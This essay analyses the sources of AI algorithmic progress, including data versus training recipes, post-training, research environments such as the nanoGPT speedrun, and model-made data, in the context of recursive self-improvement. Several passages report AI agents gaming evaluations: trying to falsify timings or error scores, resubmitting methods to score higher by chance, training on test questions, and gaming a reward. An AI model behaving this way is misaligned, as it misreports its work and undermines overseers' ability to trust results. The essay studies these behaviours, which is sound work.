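Many recipe changes are valuable because they make large training runs possible at all. As models grow and training spreads over more chips, memory runs out and the adjustments to a model's numbers can grow uncontrollably or shrink to nothing. A change that prevents this may save little computation in a small run that would have succeeded without it, so the 3.7 figure probably understates what the recipes were worth to a leading laboratory.

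The other is that careful selection may help small models more. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may be able to train on a lot of it and still learn what is useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages dozens of times, and Patel and Han cite evidence that this works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality. Companies have worsened the problem by training leading models on up to 100 times as much text as their size calls for, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

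Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper that goes further and claims that, with enough computation, it is best not to filter data at all. But there is some evidence that the gain from better data persists at computing budgets well above Patel and Han's. Li and colleagues (2024), using between 10²⁰ and 10²² operations, reported a tenfold gain for their own curated collection. Most of the older web collections they studied were within a factor of three of one another.

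The choice of test may also bias the estimate. If the people who built the newer collections chose text that raised scores on benchmarks like those in OLMES, some of the 12-fold gain reflects better preparation for that type of question. Training on more useful text is legitimate progress, but the gain on other work could be smaller.

The experiment also leaves out synthetic data, which laboratories use widely. Patel and Han warn that pre-training progress could stall if synthetic data can't extend the supply of text, because selecting from a fixed collection can improve it only so much. They say they have no particular reason to think this is happening.

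### Millidge's case for data

Before this experiment, the best-known argument for the importance of data came from Beren Millidge, who thinks that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Patel introduces him in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) as chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models.

The Epoch AI essay gives the main evidence that much past progress came from data, and calls Millidge's argument for this view the best its author knows of. Laboratories have moved from barely sorted web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want their models to do well. They have also worked hard to obtain this data, and one supplier alone, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Millidge also cites Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained largely on synthetic text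 and did well for their small size.

The essay also supports this by comparing GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs aren't that different. Either something other than the design improved a great deal, or the tenfold estimate is too high.

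Synthetic data can produce very large apparent gains, especially through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training computation, though that 3% excludes the computation used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the computation needed for existing abilities without improving the best model. The essay also leaves open whether these gains explain the overall pace of progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

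Millidge's evidence also mixes kinds of data that Greenblatt wants to separate. Surge's revenue mostly reflects human work, while the Phi models and better web filters reflect the work of other models and of researchers who choose what text to use.

### Algorithms whose gains grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They set out to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

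First they took a small Transformer, the type of model behind almost all of today's language models, and changed one component at a time. Most changes gave a gain of less than a factor of 2. Together with the switch from the LSTM, an older design, the gains should have multiplied to 21.7. When the group made all the changes at once, the gain was only 7.9. As in Patel and Han's experiment, the separately measured gains overlapped.

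They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, as method B's does in the table. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach modest performance and about a twenty-ninth to reach better performance. They extend the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimate a 352-fold gain.

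A second scale-dependent change came in 2022, when the Chinchilla paper showed that developers should increase the amount of training text in step with the size of the model, rather than put most of their extra computation into size. Gundlach and colleagues credit this change with a further factor of 3.7. The remaining changes in their reconstruction together contribute a factor of 2.6, which brings the total to about 3,360. Measured in doublings, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that total.

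On this account, much of the progress that looked like a steady stream of inventions came from two changes whose benefits grew as companies spent more on computation. The estimated rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. A series of ever-larger Transformers of one modern type appears to gain about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but when compared with an ordinary Transformer, it has an initial advantage that doesn't grow.

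The weakest step is the extrapolation from very small models to compute budgets many thousands of times larger. Forethought thinks the true dependence on scale may be even stronger, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture of experts, a popular model design, always gives a 2-fold gain, while two other studies found 7-fold and 20-fold gains at large budgets. (These "experts" are parts of the model, not human specialists.) Cunningham and colleagues interpret the overall pattern differently, suggesting that researchers may have found methods that work best at scale because budgets were growing, and might have found others if budgets had stayed fixed. That possibility matters for recursive self-improvement with limited chips, but it doesn't settle the role of data.

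The 88% does too, because Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their total of 3,360. They ran no experiments on different data sets and considered published estimates of the gain from data (a factor of 3 at most) too uncertain to include. Data could account for some of the factor of 6.5 between their total and 22,000, but so could better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small inventions or an error in the extrapolation.

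Their measure would also have made it hard to credit data fully. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts a fixed piece of text. A model trained on textbooks may answer science questions better than one trained on forum posts but predict forum posts worse, so judging by loss on forum text would make the textbooks look like the worse data. Josephson's team also measured loss and treated data as fixed, so its results have the same limitation.

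The two experiments conflict much less than they seem to. Patel and Han start in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest algorithmic change in Gundlach and colleagues' history, the switch to Transformers. Small models also benefit little from the Chinchilla correction. The remaining changes are mostly minor, and the two groups find similar gains from them, 3.7 and 2.6. Josephson's team got a gain of about 3.5 from three such changes on a small version of GPT-2.

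Data probably accounted for most of the gain in small public models after 2019. Its share could be smaller at the leading laboratories, since gains from better training recipes tend to grow with scale and gains from data filtering may shrink. But these laboratories also have private and synthetic data that public datasets lack, which could make the share larger.

### Curated data and expert-made data

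Even if better data accounted for a very large share of past progress, that would be evidence of a shortage of experts only if experts had made that data and nothing else could have replaced their work. The public collections don't meet the first condition, because people wrote the text for their own reasons and researchers improved the collections by gathering more pages, extracting the text more cleanly and filtering it better.

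Greenblatt had made this point on the podcast before the results came out. Patel thought that paid experts explained part of the improvement in pre-training data, but Greenblatt thought they explained very little of it. He considered the improvement from OpenWebText to FineWeb, another large filtered web collection, to be algorithmic, because researchers can study it with some chips and no experts. He accepted that the internet has also grown, but expected this to matter much less than better scraping and selection.

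Patel and Han's experiment offers some support. By the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10¹⁹ operations would read roughly six billion tokens. OpenWebText has nine billion. If they sized their models this way, OpenWebText was big enough, and the 12-fold gain came from better text rather than more of it. But a larger pool of web pages also contains more good ones to choose from. To separate the two effects, someone would have to apply the 2025 filters to a 2019 scrape.

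Filtering now takes less human judgement per page. Reddit users in effect chose the pages for OpenWebText by voting. In the newer collections, a classifier can score billions of pages once researchers have set the criteria.

AI could plausibly do much of this research by proposing a filter, training a small model on the result, checking the score and trying again. *DataDecide* (2025) tested how well small runs predict the results of larger ones, using 25 text collections and models of up to a billion parameters. When it compared two collections using models with 150 million parameters, the better one also won at a billion about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Small tests are therefore useful and take little compute, but they still pick the wrong collection about one time in five when the larger model is less than seven times the size. The gap between a test model and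 a leading model is far wider, so automated researchers would need some large runs to check their choices.

They would also need a trustworthy score. A multiple-choice test works for general knowledge, but a filter can't learn to select text that teaches good research taste unless someone can measure research taste. A filter also can't find knowledge that nobody has written down. Patel's argument about tacit knowledge could still apply to curated data in these two cases.

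Patel and Han agree that their result is compatible with Greenblatt's view. They write that if researchers have been improving data by trial and error, that progress might speed up a lot once AI automates the research.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He thinks this is because competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers, while training tricks are harder to copy. If he is right, data is the main driver of progress. But this copying also makes expertise less scarce for every company except the leader, because the leader's experts indirectly teach its rivals' models too.

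The kind of data that drove progress also affects how much a chip shortage would slow the loop. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that better algorithms may yield little progress without larger training runs. The Epoch AI essay points out that this worry applies less to gains from data. It raises the possibility of a software intelligence explosion driven only by better reinforcement-learning environments. Its author doesn't know how far that could go, and data gains might also depend on scale.

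### Why post-training could be different

Experts do most of their paid work for post-training (the supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training), which Patel and Han's experiment did not include. The models in the experiment were also far too small to attempt the kind of tasks experts design. A better score on easy multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence of how much a banker's spreadsheet or a lawyer's rubric adds to a model like Mythos.

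Post-training has driven much of the recent progress. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the pre-training loss of the company's models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it then barely moved for almost three years, up to GPT-5.2. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

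Companies also began to hire specialists in large numbers in those years, so Patel could take the flat loss as evidence for his view. But the same years brought reinforcement learning on reasoning, better environments and much more AI labour to build them, and we can't use the loss figures to separate the effects of these changes. A test based on one company's code might also miss improvements in pre-training for other subjects.

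In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 until then. Better data, larger models and better recipes could each have contributed, and some of the change may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. The acceleration came after the years that Patel and Han studied, so their division of progress between data and recipes may no longer hold even for pre-training.

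Estimates of progress in post-training are much rougher. The Epoch AI essay lists three. One study found that individual techniques usually gave a compute-equivalent gain of 5 to 30 times. Another put the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly 10 times on science and mathematics tests. Anthropic has offered an informal figure of threefold a year without explaining it. According to the essay, there is too little public data on post-training compute to establish a trend. None of the three estimates separates the contribution of experts from that of methods or environments.

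DeepSeek's account of its September 2026 model is one of the few public explanations of what caused progress at this stage, but the company didn't publish a version trained on older data for comparison.

In a post-training counterpart to Patel and Han's grid, experimenters would start from one strong pre-trained model and train it with every combination of 2024 and 2026 training methods, environments and expert-made data. They would have to score the eight resulting models on long professional tasks that none of the data sets had targeted. Many of the 2026 environments contain experts' work, so the experimenters would also need records of who or what built each one, which only the laboratories and their suppliers have.

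## Whether environments can teach AI research itself

The self-improvement loop needs models that keep getting better at AI research. On the Dwarkesh podcast, Patel said recent progress in mathematics had shown him how fast models can improve once a program can check their work. Greenblatt thinks AI research is in some ways even better suited to this kind of training than mathematics is.

### Greenblatt's case

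Greenblatt would start with small training runs. A company could give its model eight H100 AI chips and reward it for training the best possible model of about GPT-2's size. Other tasks could ask for an image classifier or a video generator, and Patel suggested asking for a model that gets better at a game the more it plays. No company can pre-train a frontier model thousands of times for practice, so Greenblatt would add short post-training runs on larger existing models and a few experiments at full scale.

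Partial progress on these tasks is measurable. A mathematician often can't tell whether an unfinished proof is close to working, but someone trying to halve a model's training time can see when they are halfway there. Measurable progress helps reinforcement learning, which needs attempts with different scores. Suppose four attempts to speed up a training program cut its running time by 0%, 0.3%, 0.8% and 1.5%. The table applies the advantage formula from *DeepSeek-R1* to two ways of scoring them.

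| Time saved | Advantage if the reward is the time saved | Advantage if only a 2% saving passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.14 | 0 |
| 0.3% | −0.62 | 0 |
| 0.8% | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1.5% | 1.50 | 0 |

Improvements also tend to accumulate. Ten changes that each cut training time by 2% together cut it by about 18%, so a model can practise finding one small gain at a time and the company can keep them all. Gains don't always combine this way, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they applied several older changes together.

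Greenblatt would also train models to find the kind of bugs that, according to rumours Patel mentioned, have ruined several large training runs. The company would hide a subtle bug in a training program and reward the model for pointing it out. Grading is easy because whoever planted the bug knows where it is. Greenblatt thinks most such bugs show up in small experiments, although some may appear only in a moderately large run on many chips.

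Finally, a company can turn its own research into training material. When a model tests a new training method in its real work, researchers can often tell afterwards whether it did well. They can then reinforce the successful attempt directly or turn the experiment into a new environment. Forethought notes that AI companies also have unrestricted access to the setting where these models will work, so they can study where a model goes wrong.

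### The nanoGPT speedrun as an environment

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs until its prediction error on a held-out sample of web text falls to 3.28. They can change the model's design, the training algorithm and the code. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

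The contest's history supports Greenblatt's claim that gains stack. From January 2025, contributors cut the time by 57% through many small changes, none of them worth more than 8%, as METR found when it studied the speedrun in July 2026. METR also ran AI agents on the task, and its set-up has the same four parts as the calendar task:

- The starting state is the program behind record 78, which took 85.56 seconds.
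- The permitted actions are editing one file and running experiments on up to 32 chips.
- The prompt asks the agent to reach the target error sooner.
- The grader is a separate program that the agent can't edit. It keeps the time and measures the error.

METR had to protect the grader because agents tried to cheat on earlier versions. An agent that controlled the clock could report a false time, and one that calculated its own error could make up the number. The protected program now measures the time and calculates the error, and it also checks that the model starts untrained.

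Chance is a harder problem, since the same program takes slightly longer on some runs than on others. Suppose times typically vary by half a second. The average of eight runs then varies by about 0.18 seconds, so a real 1% gain of 0.86 seconds would be detectable. But if an agent tries 100 useless changes and keeps the one with the best average, that change will appear to save about 0.44 seconds, or half a percent. METR therefore reran every promising solution at least 40 times, and the apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared.

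Even an accurate time leaves out much of what makes a research result valuable. Muon, a training algorithm first invented for the speedrun, is now widely used, but its score reflected only the seconds it saved. A setting that happens to suit this one small model can save just as many. The rules also fix the text the model trains on, so participants can't improve their times by finding better data, which Patel and Han found to be the larger source of progress in small models. And a run this small can't show whether a change would still help a model thousands of times larger.

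METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 for computing and experiments over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made the program about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. METR estimates from interviews with contributors and a language model's estimates that a 1% improvement by people costs very roughly $2,500. At that rate, people might have achieved about 4% for the same money.

Agents did better on small budgets. METR calculates an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement, and gets $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures are sensitive to the cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120 if people needed only $1,000 for each 1% of improvement, and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

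The speedrun's maintainer, who reviewed the two best agents' changes for METR, thought about 70% of the ideas were good enough to accept. The favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the agent found by studying its own timing logs. The maintainer rejected tricks that worked only because they fitted the exact target error of 3.28, such as freezing part of the model once its error came within 0.001 of that target. Most of the agents' work was "fiddling with knobs" and less likely to help other models.

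The task had a clear score, and people had chosen the goal, built the grader and checked the results. Under these conditions, the agents found real improvements without human ideas. METR concludes that agents working alone have so far had little effect on the speedrun, though people working with agents might achieve much more.

Another difficulty is that training on the speedrun would be expensive. At $10,000 an attempt, a group of 16 would cost $160,000, while Mechanize assumed $7.50 for each attempt at an ordinary coding task. METR thinks its agents wasted many experiments, so the cost could fall a lot, but a company would still want much shorter attempts, which might teach the wrong habits. METR's agents turned to simple adjustments early in their runs, whereas one human contributor worked 25 hours on a record and spent about 20 of them looking for a hypothesis. If each attempt ends after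 an hour, adjusting settings may be the best strategy.

A company could make progress easier by starting from an older record, but the model may have memorized the later improvements. When METR started Opus 4.7 from record 12, the agent wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and used ideas from later records. A laboratory's unpublished experiments would avoid this problem, so Greenblatt's idea of turning them into environments is more attractive.

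### Research with slow or costly feedback

Patel accepted much of this argument, but he doubted that practice on small tasks would produce new ways of thinking about a problem. His example was scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model's error falls as the model, its data and its computation grow. They eventually had a measurable benefit, because they helped researchers train GPT-4 better. But someone first had to think of the question, decide which models to train and find a pattern in the results. Similarly, in mathematics, he had seen models find counterexamples but not invent anything like group theory.

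Greenblatt answered that machine learning is shallow compared with mathematics. He said anyone in the field can explain scaling laws quickly, whereas the deepest ideas in mathematics take a long time to understand. Patel thought the easy ideas might be gone by 2030. Greenblatt said this could be right, but he expected most later progress to come from complicated infrastructure and good intuitions about experiments rather than deep insight.

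Some research ideas are easy to explain but hard to find, such as using small training runs to predict the results of large ones. A company could build an environment where a model trains several small networks and is rewarded for predicting the error of a larger one. This would probably teach the model to use scaling laws, and perhaps to improve them. But the environment's designer would already know that such predictions were worth studying, and realizing that was a large part of the original discovery.

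Greenblatt thinks models mainly lack taste in the details of research, such as a feel for which training approaches will work. In his view, they can already match mediocre researchers, but mediocre researchers aren't much help. Similarly, METR reports that in a survey Anthropic published with an earlier model, Mythos Preview, 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

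He thinks decisions about large experiments are the hardest part of the job to verify. Before a frontier training run, researchers have to decide what goes into it, which settings to use and which trial runs would reduce the risk. METR notes that the value of some pre-training methods may become clear only after millions of dollars of computation. A company can't repeat its largest training run 16 times to learn which decision was best, the way it can compare 16 attempts at a coding task.

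Greenblatt's remedy is to make large runs more predictable and, if necessary, smaller, so that researchers can study each scale more thoroughly. This depends on small runs predicting the results of larger ones well, and the *DataDecide* results suggest that they do so imperfectly.

Tom Reed objects that much of the knowledge needed for AI research isn't in any dataset. Transformer's account lists skills such as designing experiments, running huge computing clusters and coordinating dozens of research projects at once. People learn these skills through experience and leave much of what they learn unwritten. A more sample-efficient model wouldn't help, because the data doesn't exist yet. Reed also expects even a very good automated researcher to be weak at coming up with new paradigms.

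This is a strong argument against relying on demonstrations, but it applies to only part of what environments can teach. A model can learn an unwritten skill through practice if something can score the result. For example, a model could learn to sense that a cluster is about to fail by managing simulated clusters and seeing which ones stay up, even if no engineer has written down how to do it. Coordinating dozens of research projects is different, because a single attempt may take a year and nobody can rerun that year with different decisions. So whether a skill is tacit matters less than how quickly and cheaply someone can judge the outcome.

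Skills learned through reinforcement learning still seem to transfer only to a limited extent to other tasks, which is one reason even Forethought thinks a data shortage could delay the automation of AI research. If transfer stays limited, companies may need data for most parts of a very complicated job, either from recordings of researchers' screens or from environments that together cover the whole range of research tasks. Greenblatt expects enough transfer to fill many of the gaps.

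### Agents that improve other models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the best evidence for Greenblatt's view. (Chen here is Chen Yueh-Han of the Anthropic Fellows Program, not the Chen of Alibaba's Qwen team.) In the study, agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. Five agents running Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared the results with the other agents.

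For each behaviour, the agents saw their scores on three to five tests. Each score was the fraction of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the new method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third got zero, while one that closed 40% on all three got 0.4. Agents therefore had to find general improvements. For all ten behaviours, the agents' top methods also beat the original models on a further test that the agents had never seen.

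For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents.

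Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, so current agents can choose a method without expert guidance, at least when they can easily test many methods. People still chose the behaviours, validated the tests and set the rules. The agents have nothing to optimise when a new kind of failure has no test.

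Chen and colleagues also came closer to the self-improvement loop by having Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. It tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This shows that a model can help train one somewhat stronger than itself. But Sonnet 5 had optimised its data against the same kind of audit, and the experiment measured the new model's behaviour without testing whether it was more capable.

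Cheating was rare and took familiar forms. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for it, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance.

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang et al., 2026) examined whether agents change course when their approach stops working. It analysed 1,338 attempts at PostTrainBench, in which an agent has ten hours and one chip to improve a small model's score on a set test. The agents were good at running experiments and fixing faults. But in 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs, they changed their overall strategy (the training algorithm, source of data or sequence of stages) only 74 times, or 2.1%.

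The initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the problem. Claude Code usually started by training all of a model's parameters on example answers, while Codex usually started by training only a small part of them. On the hardest mathematics test, where scores stayed near zero, no agent changed strategy in more than 10.6% of cases.

Lim and colleagues then gave an agent a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that reviewed its results. With this help, the agent closed 75% of the gap between the untrained model and its developer's finished version, compared with 49% without it. Yet the agent followed all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions for improving its current strategy and none of the 21 for changing strategy.

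When one instruction from a person made the agent switch strategies partway through, it did better on all three tests than when it continued by itself from the same point with the same remaining budget. The largest difference was 17.44 points. A human review before training started only changed which strategy the agent stuck with.

Although the task had a clear score, human judgement about what to try still helped a good deal. Switching rarely can be reasonable with only ten hours available, but the improvement after the human instruction suggests that it was often a mistake here. The agent in these trials was Opus 4.6, and newer models may behave differently. Lim and colleagues tried some, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, but found that the models' results varied a great deal or that the models trained on the test questions.

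How people organise the agents may matter too. For two of the behaviours in Chen and colleagues' experiment, agents did switch to a different training algorithm once it performed better. Those agents began each round in a fresh session and could see what had worked for others. In one trial, removing the shared forum reduced the share of the gap that agents closed from 23% to 17%.

Lim and colleagues recommend rewarding the decision to change strategy. An environment could start the model partway through a stalled project, where the model can raise its score only by changing strategy.

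### Open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without giving them access to scores. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect changes in the character of the data given to a model for tables. Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credit to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

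They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing set-ups. People fixed one software fault, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but gave no scientific guidance. The authors found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

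The agents responded poorly when those ideas ran into problems. They rejected promising hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then settled for less interesting ones. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. After a few detection methods failed in the table study, the agent claimed that no such method could work.

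A second attempt at the table question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar problems, although this agent spent all its money in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues, some of whom were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, acknowledge that two papers are a very small sample and that the reviewers knew an AI had written the work. They also don't know how much frontier research is as open-ended as a conference paper. If most of it consists of improving results on known measures, these failures matter less for recursive self-improvement.

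The experiment suggests that an AI reviewer might be able to grade research. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. If an AI can judge research better than it can do research, its reviews could provide rewards for training. But both papers were bad, so the results can't show whether the reviewer would recognise a good one. The reviewer also listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments.

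### Training models to judge ideas

Research taste could become a verifiable task if models learned to predict the results of completed experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether leading models could tell which of two research ideas had worked better. Models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, even with help finding relevant papers.

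Training can make language models considerably better at predicting which research methods will work. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) tested this with 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards. For each pair, a model read the research goal and a description of both methods, without their names or results, and predicted which had scored higher. After training on about nine tenths of the pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model was right 77.1% of the time on the rest. GPT-5, without this training, was right 61.1% of the time.

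A version trained by reinforcement learning to explain its reasoning reached 71.35%. Reinforcement learning alone hadn't worked, because the model gamed the reward and gave incomplete explanations. So Mule and colleagues first showed it examples of reasoning, including some from GPT-5 that had led to correct answers.

This is direct evidence that a model can learn one part of research taste from a clear score. Experts didn't have to write new material for most of the training pairs, although human researchers had invented the methods and run the experiments. But choosing between two ideas for a given benchmark is easier than thinking of a good idea or deciding which benchmark matters. The leaderboards also contain mostly methods that someone thought worth publishing, while much of a researcher's skill is recognising ideas that will fail. Laboratories could train models on their own failed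 experiments if they have kept good records.

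## What happens to data once models match the best researchers

Models can learn from records of old experiments which of people's ideas worked. Once they judge ideas as well as the best researchers, they need lessons that nobody has recorded. In a Forethought essay of 8 September 2026, senior research fellow Tom Davidson examines whether that need would stop a software intelligence explosion. He concludes that data would slow the explosion in two ways but leave it accelerating.

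Davidson isn't worried about the quantity of data. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion extrapolate gains in efficiency, meaning the same ability from less computation and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. The amount of data couldn't grow much anyway, because training on ten times as much takes far more computation and the stock of chips would hardly change. He allows one exception, for reinforcement learning, where a model today may take hundreds or thousands of steps before it gets a score. Scoring each step would let it learn more from every task, but a company could make that gain only once.

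### Above the human-quality ceiling

So far, companies have improved their data mainly by making better use of what people already know or have made. They filter out bad web pages, have bankers record what they know, and build environments in which models rebuild software that people wrote. These methods bring the data closer to the quality of the best human work, which is above that of a good undergraduate's solutions but would be below that of a superintelligence's.

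Once models match the best researchers, human experts can no longer supply better data, so AI companies have to create it. If a company wants its model to design better experiments than any living researcher, it can't buy a recording of someone doing so. Its models have to spend a long time on each design, find some way to check the result, and then train on the best ones. This uses chips the company also needs for research.

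Human ability isn't a sharp ceiling, because an expert can write a task that she can't solve but whose answer she can check. A model's successful attempt is then better than any demonstration she could have given. Forethought notes that experts already build environments with such tasks. Davidson therefore expects further improvement to be harder at the human level, but he doesn't expect it to stop there.

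How much this matters depends on how much of progress comes from better data. Davidson points out that forecasts of an explosion, including his own, extrapolate measured "algorithmic progress", and that a large part of it may be better data. As a rough guide, better data, measured separately, contributed about two thirds of the doublings in efficiency in Patel and Han's small models. If researchers also spent two thirds of their effort on data, and each improvement in data then took twice the effort, every step of progress would take about 1.7 times as long (1/3 + 2/3 × 2). If each improvement in data took 2.5 times the effort, every step would take twice as long. The slowdown would be smaller if researchers could switch to improving recipes.

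Data in many areas has been approaching the ceiling for years, so some evidence may already be available. Davidson says that if progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. METR found that progress at Anthropic sped up after October 2025, which is consistent with a small effect. But AI labour also grew quickly in that period, which could have hidden a larger effect.

### The paradigm tax

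New inventions create a different problem. Models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of blog posts, tutorials and forum answers about it, and programs that use it. If AI researchers invent something equally important, that material won't exist for it. Davidson calls the disadvantage of lacking this material the paradigm tax.

Keeping models up to date with new techniques takes a lot of data, because today's models learn from vastly more text than a person does. A few papers might be enough for a good human researcher to learn a new technique, but not for a model of this kind. So AI could match people at research that uses today's techniques, speed up progress for a while, and then become worse than people at using the techniques it has just invented. New programming languages and new ways of organising research would add to the problem, because the old code and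 environments would teach outdated habits.

In the nanoGPT speedrun, Opus 4.7 used published improvements when it started from an old record, but agents that started from a recent one mostly adjusted settings. This is only weak evidence for the tax, because the easiest improvements had also been made by then.

A company can teach its models a new technique by having them write many varied examples of it in use and then training them on those examples. It can also improve sample efficiency, so that models need fewer examples, or find ways for a model to learn more during a long task without retraining. If all of these are too expensive, the company can keep using the old techniques, but it forgoes any gains from the new ones.

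Davidson expects the tax to disappear late in the intelligence explosion, once models learn about as efficiently as people. AI may then have the advantage, because thousands of copies of a model could read everything about a brand-new method and practise it in parallel, while no person would have years of experience with it.

### Checking, longer thinking and self-play

Both costs depend on how well models can produce their own training material. One way to do this is to practise on tasks that are easier to check than to solve. Finding the prime factors of a huge number can take years, but a computer can check the answer almost instantly by multiplying the factors together. A model that rarely solves such a task can still learn from its few successes, because the check doesn't depend on the model's ability.

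A model can also think for a long time and then learn to reach the same answer quickly. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of quick attempts, and its wrong answers are all different. The most common answer in 100 attempts will almost certainly be right, and training on it can improve the model's quick attempts. The improved model can then spend the same amount of thinking on harder questions. But if half of the attempts give the same wrong answer, the most common answer will usually be wrong, and training will reinforce the mistake. This method is therefore much safer when something outside the model can check the answers.

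AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, combined longer thinking with self-play, in which a system learns by competing against itself. It was given the rules of chess but no human games. In each position, a neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search then used those suggestions to look many moves ahead and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training taught the network to prefer the search's moves and to predict the game's result. The stronger network then improved the search in the next games. According to Transformer, AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training.

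Chess was unusually well suited to learning through self-play. The program had the exact rules, so practice games were just like real ones, and it could play millions of them. The rules also determined who had won, so grading was automatic and always correct. Because the opponent was always a copy of the program, the difficulty rose at the same pace as its skill.

AI research lacks most of these advantages. A small training run is an imperfect guide to a large one, and grading results takes chips and time. Learning can be much slower outside a perfect simulation. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that self-driving cars followed a similar path to AlphaZero's but took decades, because safety and practical problems limited the speed of each round of learning.

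Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, which responded to a forecast of a very fast intelligence explosion, doubted that language models would improve the way AlphaZero did. It predicted that they would become reliable at many tasks instead of superhuman at a few. The fast progress in mathematics that impressed Patel makes this prediction less convincing for tasks where a program can check the answer, but it remains reasonable for work that is hard to check.

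### What model-made data has achieved so far

When a program can check the answers, models can learn a great deal from their own attempts, as R1-Zero did. This works even when models write the tasks, as in *Absolute Zero* and *DeepSeek-V3.2*. Of these, *Absolute Zero* came closest to self-play.

The failures mostly occurred where the check was weak or depended on the model's own judgement, as with unchecked web environments and model-written rubrics. Extra computing time didn't make those rubrics as good as human ones, which is a reason to be cautious about distilling longer thinking. But *Writer-R1* got useful rubrics from a better process, so some of these failures were due to the method used.

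Forethought adds, without giving figures, that model-made data is often less effective than human data, and that purely model-made collections often do worse than mixtures with some human data. If mixtures continue to do better, this would matter most for the paradigm tax, because a brand-new technique would have no human data to mix in.

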